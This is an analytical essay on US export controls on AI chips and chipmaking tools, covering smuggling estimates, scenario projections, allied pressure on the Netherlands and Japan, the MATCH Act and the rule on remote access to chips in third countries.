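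Estimates of smuggling rose sharply in late 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. At roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips, about as many as the Commerce Department had licensed by May.

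Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from customs records. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for trade between the two. China reports 75 times as much of this trade as Taiwan does. The category includes ordinary servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they were AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade visible in these records was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. The method is good at detecting a large hidden trade but less reliable for counting chips, because it infers a shipment's contents from its price.

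Investigators still lack a firm count. On 3 December Nvidia's Jensen Huang could not or would not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers. McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed had only $33 million in assets at the end of 2023, but secured Alibaba as a major customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean.

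Smuggling on this scale means the controls denied China fewer chips than the rules imply. It also weakens the scarcity argument, because some of the Chinese progress that Swarajya and others attribute to a shortage of chips may have depended on smuggled ones.

### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates what would happen if Washington closed these gaps. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

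In one scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent advanced chips through large American cloud providers. The US advantage peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and then shrinks. In the other, Washington enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which widens the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production.

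| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures also bear on the argument that controls backfire by speeding up China's chip industry. If strict enforcement were the only reason Chinese production grew quickly instead of slowly, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the transactional policy with slow growth. On Rhodium's numbers, even in this extreme case, faster Chinese production would only cancel the benefit of enforcement by 2030. However, China would have a stronger chip industry after 2030, a period the scenarios do not cover.

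The scenarios compare two policies, so they include a counterfactual, which the measures of what has already happened lack. But the scenarios are projections based on the assumption that enforcement can work, although Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely. They also cover only computing power, not how much it would improve American models.

The value of a temporary lead also depends on how AI develops. Rhodium describes a dispute over whether AI that builds its own successors without human help would give the first country to develop it a decisive advantage. If so, even a short delay for China could matter a great deal, whereas more gradual progress would give China longer to catch up. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without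 investment at home.

### Verdicts on technology denial

Kilcrease's April 2026 review covers twenty cases of US economic pressure, including four attempts to keep technology from a rival. Kilcrease rates the AI and chip controls a success and the controls on Russia since 2022 a failure, and gives a mixed rating to the Cold War controls and the restrictions on the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE.

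Kilcrease attributes the differences mainly to whether the United States and a few partners controlled something the target could not get elsewhere. Russia needed fairly ordinary electronics, which many distributors handled and China could supply. Advanced AI chips depend on machines that only a handful of companies make. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and US officials persuaded the Dutch government to block their sale to China. On an optimistic estimate, a Chinese prototype might produce working chips by 2030, but Kilcrease concludes that replacing ASML's machines would probably take China more than a decade.

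Kilcrease does not think DeepSeek's models mean that the controls failed, because Chinese companies would probably have advanced faster with legal access to Western technology. This judgement is plausible, but the case study did not measure how fast they would have advanced. Kilcrease also limits the success rating to short-term, narrow measures and warns that poor enforcement could undo it. The review came out before the smuggling revelations of late 2026, which weaken its case for the chip controls more than its case for the controls on chipmaking machines.

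The rating could also change as Chinese companies improve. The Soviet Union was good at stealing Western technology but poor at building on it, so it tended to stay a step behind. Chinese companies, by contrast, have repeatedly turned foreign technology into their own globally competitive products.

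## US pressure on allied and partner governments

Kilcrease's favourable verdict on the chip controls rests on the assumption that China cannot buy the same machines and chips elsewhere. Whether it can depends on other governments, because most of the important companies are not American. The Netherlands has ASML, whose lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light, and Japan has Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips that Nvidia designs, and data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere can rent those chips to Chinese companies that could not freely import them.

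Washington made no demand of China's government when it imposed the main controls, but it has made many demands of allied and partner governments. Its dealings with them are therefore a better test of Drezner's prediction that allies make larger concessions than adversaries.

### How US rules reach foreign companies

Washington can restrict foreign companies without their governments' consent. Its main tool is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which dates from 1959 and applies US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. Separate "de minimis" rules cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts.

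*Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how the Biden administration extended both rules. In October 2023 it cut the permitted share of American content in advanced lithography machines to zero. In December 2024 it claimed authority over restricted foreign-made tools if the plant that made them, or a major component of that plant, contained a single US chip. Almost every chip factory uses some American equipment or design software, so few companies are beyond US authority.

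South Korean companies reduced their exports of advanced chips to China to comply with the US rules, although their government passed no export control law of its own. In return for this kind of cooperation, Washington had to let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC keep sending restricted technology, except the most advanced, to their own factories in China.

These rules also give foreign companies a reason to stop using American parts. Similar restrictions on satellites helped cut US companies' share of the world market from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

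### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

The Dutch government was keeping ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China before October 2022. The US government then wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict less advanced equipment, but it announced its own rules before either had agreed.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. That July, Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, without naming China as the target. In September the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced models of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls* noted that Washington's October 2023 update aligned US rules with the Dutch and Japanese ones.

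China benefited from the delay. Its chipmakers stockpiled DUV machines before the Dutch limits took effect, and SMIC has used such machines to make AI chips for Huawei.

Washington combined threats with offers. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, quotes a former Biden administration official who told them that the Dutch had agreed only "under significant duress". The official described extraterritorial controls as "hammers in the background" that Washington did not want to use. The administration also told allies it might impose its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology.

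According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the new US rules of December 2024 included exemptions and incentives for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands whose own controls matched American policy. Much of the reward was thus relief from a penalty that Washington had created. A few months earlier, the Dutch government had taken over the licensing of two older models of DUV lithography machines that Washington had been controlling from abroad.

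The Japanese and Dutch governments also refused some US requests. Japan was unwilling to restrict sales of chipmaking chemicals, a major export. When Washington criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for DUV machines, the Dutch government said it would not get involved. Washington also asked ASML to stop servicing machines it had already sold to Chinese companies, which would have meant breaking its contracts. The Trump administration raised the servicing issue with both governments in 2025, but at the end of 2026 members of Congress were still trying to ban such servicing.

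### Coercion or agreement?

If Japan and the Netherlands would have adopted the 2023 controls after a polite request, the controls were not concessions in Drezner's sense. The evidence of pressure is stronger for the Netherlands than for Japan. It is far from China and faces no direct military threat from it, so the Dutch government had little reason of its own to give up sales. But the account of duress comes from an American official, who may overestimate what American threats achieved.

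Japan is harder to judge because it might have restricted the equipment without a US threat. It has a territorial dispute and a long history of conflict with China, and its government had been building up its armed forces and moving closer to Washington.

The Dutch concession was also limited. China still provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, two years after the Dutch controls began. Drezner expects significant concessions from an ally only when a deadlock would hurt the ally much more than the sender. That may not have been true here, since TSMC cannot make Nvidia's best chips without ASML's machines, and a serious break with the Dutch would have hurt American companies too. This would explain why US officials were reluctant to use their strongest means of pressure.

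The Dutch controls look like a modest concession to a US threat that neither side wanted to discuss in public. Shared interests probably explain more of Japan's controls than of the Dutch ones. The Netherlands and Japan both acted before Washington carried out its harshest threats, and Washington mostly applied pressure quietly, as Drezner would expect between allies.

### When host governments take up the dispute

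In his 1999 book, Drezner made a less familiar prediction about extraterritorial sanctions. They often work on foreign companies, which have to choose between the American market and a target's market that is usually worth less to them. But the companies' home governments tend to see the sanctions as a violation of their sovereignty. Once these governments threaten a trade war and encourage the companies to resist, the United States stands to lose a lot in a dispute with a friend, and it usually prefers to back down. The home governments can foresee this, so they have a reason to escalate.

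The earlier numerical example gives the same result. If deadlock would cost an ally 10 and the sender 1, deadlock is worth a net 1.5 to the sender, so the threat is believable. If the ally's retaliation raises the sender's cost to 3, the net value falls to −0.5 and the sender is better off dropping the matter.

One of Drezner's examples is the dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration extended its sanctions to European companies that were supplying the pipeline. Most of these companies valued their American business more than their Soviet business, but European governments told them to fulfil their contracts, and Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. In the 1990s the Clinton administration also agreed with the European Union not to enforce a law that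 punished foreign companies for investing in Cuba.

The Dutch and Japanese cases up to 2025 only partly fit this pattern. Companies complied, but neither government retaliated or told its companies to defy the United States. Each government wrote its own controls, and the United States then offered exemptions from some US controls. Drezner's prediction does not cover this outcome, in which the allies kept their legal authority and the United States got much of what it wanted.

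### The Cold War precedent

The pipeline dispute also damaged CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan had restricted technology sales to the communist bloc since 1949. Lind and Mastanduno compare CoCom with today's controls and expect the same problems to recur.

CoCom's export control lists grew over time. In the 1970s US officials moved from controlling finished products to controlling the knowledge needed to make them. In the 1980s the Defense Department still wanted to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies with a "high fence", then expanded the restrictions in 2023 and again in 2024.

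Technology also leaked to the Soviet Union. Japan's Toshiba and a Norwegian company sold it milling machines that made its submarine propellers quieter and harder to track. Toshiba had refused such a sale before, but agreed to this one after learning that French companies were selling similar machines. The US Defense Department estimated that Soviet efforts to acquire technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

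Lind and Mastanduno think cooperation is harder now than it was under CoCom, even though a few friendly countries control the key technology. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals. Washington also bargains with each government separately. Lind and Mastanduno still advise against a new CoCom, because a formal body would force countries to choose sides publicly and would tempt Washington to use it in other disputes.

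This is a good reason to expect quarrels with allies, but the controls can still be useful despite them. CoCom outlasted the pipeline dispute by more than a decade, and the economist Philip Hanson, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, concluded that CoCom probably constrained the Soviet military.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, is the clearest current test of Drezner's prediction about host governments. The bill would give allies 150 days to make their limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China as strict as US limits. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose US controls on equipment from any country that had not done so (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would also cover more DUV machines. Because it makes a specific demand with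 a deadline and a penalty, the bill is economic coercion, unlike the 2022 controls on China.

Estimates of the cost to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, nearly all of ASML's annual sales in China. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, about 10 percent of ASML's revenue in 2028. The company could survive either loss, since demand for AI chips brought it record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the limits would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster.

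The Dutch government has handled the dispute much as Drezner would expect. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against the US bill. On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Four days later the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls together (Xinhua, 2026, *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*).

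Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December. French President Emmanuel Macron, standing beside him, said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress and planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

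Washington had not backed down by 5 December. The bill was not yet law, but its supporters were attaching it to the annual defence bill, with a vote expected in mid-December. According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), the bill is almost certain to pass if it stays attached. 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that the White House has told European officials only that the bill is Congress's own initiative.

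Drezner's mechanism may not yet have had a chance to work. In his theory, Washington retreats because it expects retaliation. European leaders have objected, but objections alone do little harm to the United States, and neither the Dutch government nor the EU has publicly threatened any specific measure.

Drezner wrote in 1999 that supporters of sanctions required by Congress hope to make a threat believable by taking the decision away from the president, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. He thought this rarely works, because officials still judge whether a country has complied and most such laws let the president waive the penalty. If passed, the MATCH Act would narrow this discretion by obliging the Commerce Department to act. Drezner's prediction would hold if Trump's officials still spared ASML after European protests. It would fail if the Netherlands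 and Japan tightened their rules within the 150 days, although that would support his broader claim that allies concede.

### Renting chips in third countries

The Trump administration's rule of November 2026 addresses a different gap, Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries abroad, but exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

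Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a score based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score. Operators cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work among linked data centres.

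The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters report the shipments. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor, so the host government may see the rule as commercial favouritism as well as security policy.

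The rule aims to deny China access to advanced chips, but its treatment of other governments comes close to coercion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules. However, the demand that they stop tolerating evasion is vague. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries it lists, so their governments may not know what would get them off the list.

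In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. After protests from industry and US partners, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. This resembles the retreat Drezner predicts, although a new president and American chip companies also had reasons to want the rule dropped. Foreign governments are also wary of a bill that would write powers over remote access into law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

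The five governments have reacted far more quietly than the Dutch. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after its release. The other four do not appear to have announced a position by early December. Their silence could mean that they accepted the rule, were bargaining privately or had not decided.

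Drezner's theory gives no clear forecast for Thailand, Singapore, Brazil and Indonesia, because they are hard to classify as either allies or adversaries. Their formal ties are a poor guide to how much conflict they expect with the United States. Thailand is a US treaty ally, Singapore hosts American warships without a treaty, and Brazil and Indonesia belong to the BRICS group alongside China and Russia. If formal ties did reflect conflict expectations, the theory would predict that Thailand and Singapore concede more than Brazil and Indonesia, provided a deadlock would hurt all four about equally.

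Drezner's prediction about companies is easier to apply. Data-centre operators need American chips, so the prediction is that many will drop Chinese customers or seek licences even if their governments do nothing. Operators already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.
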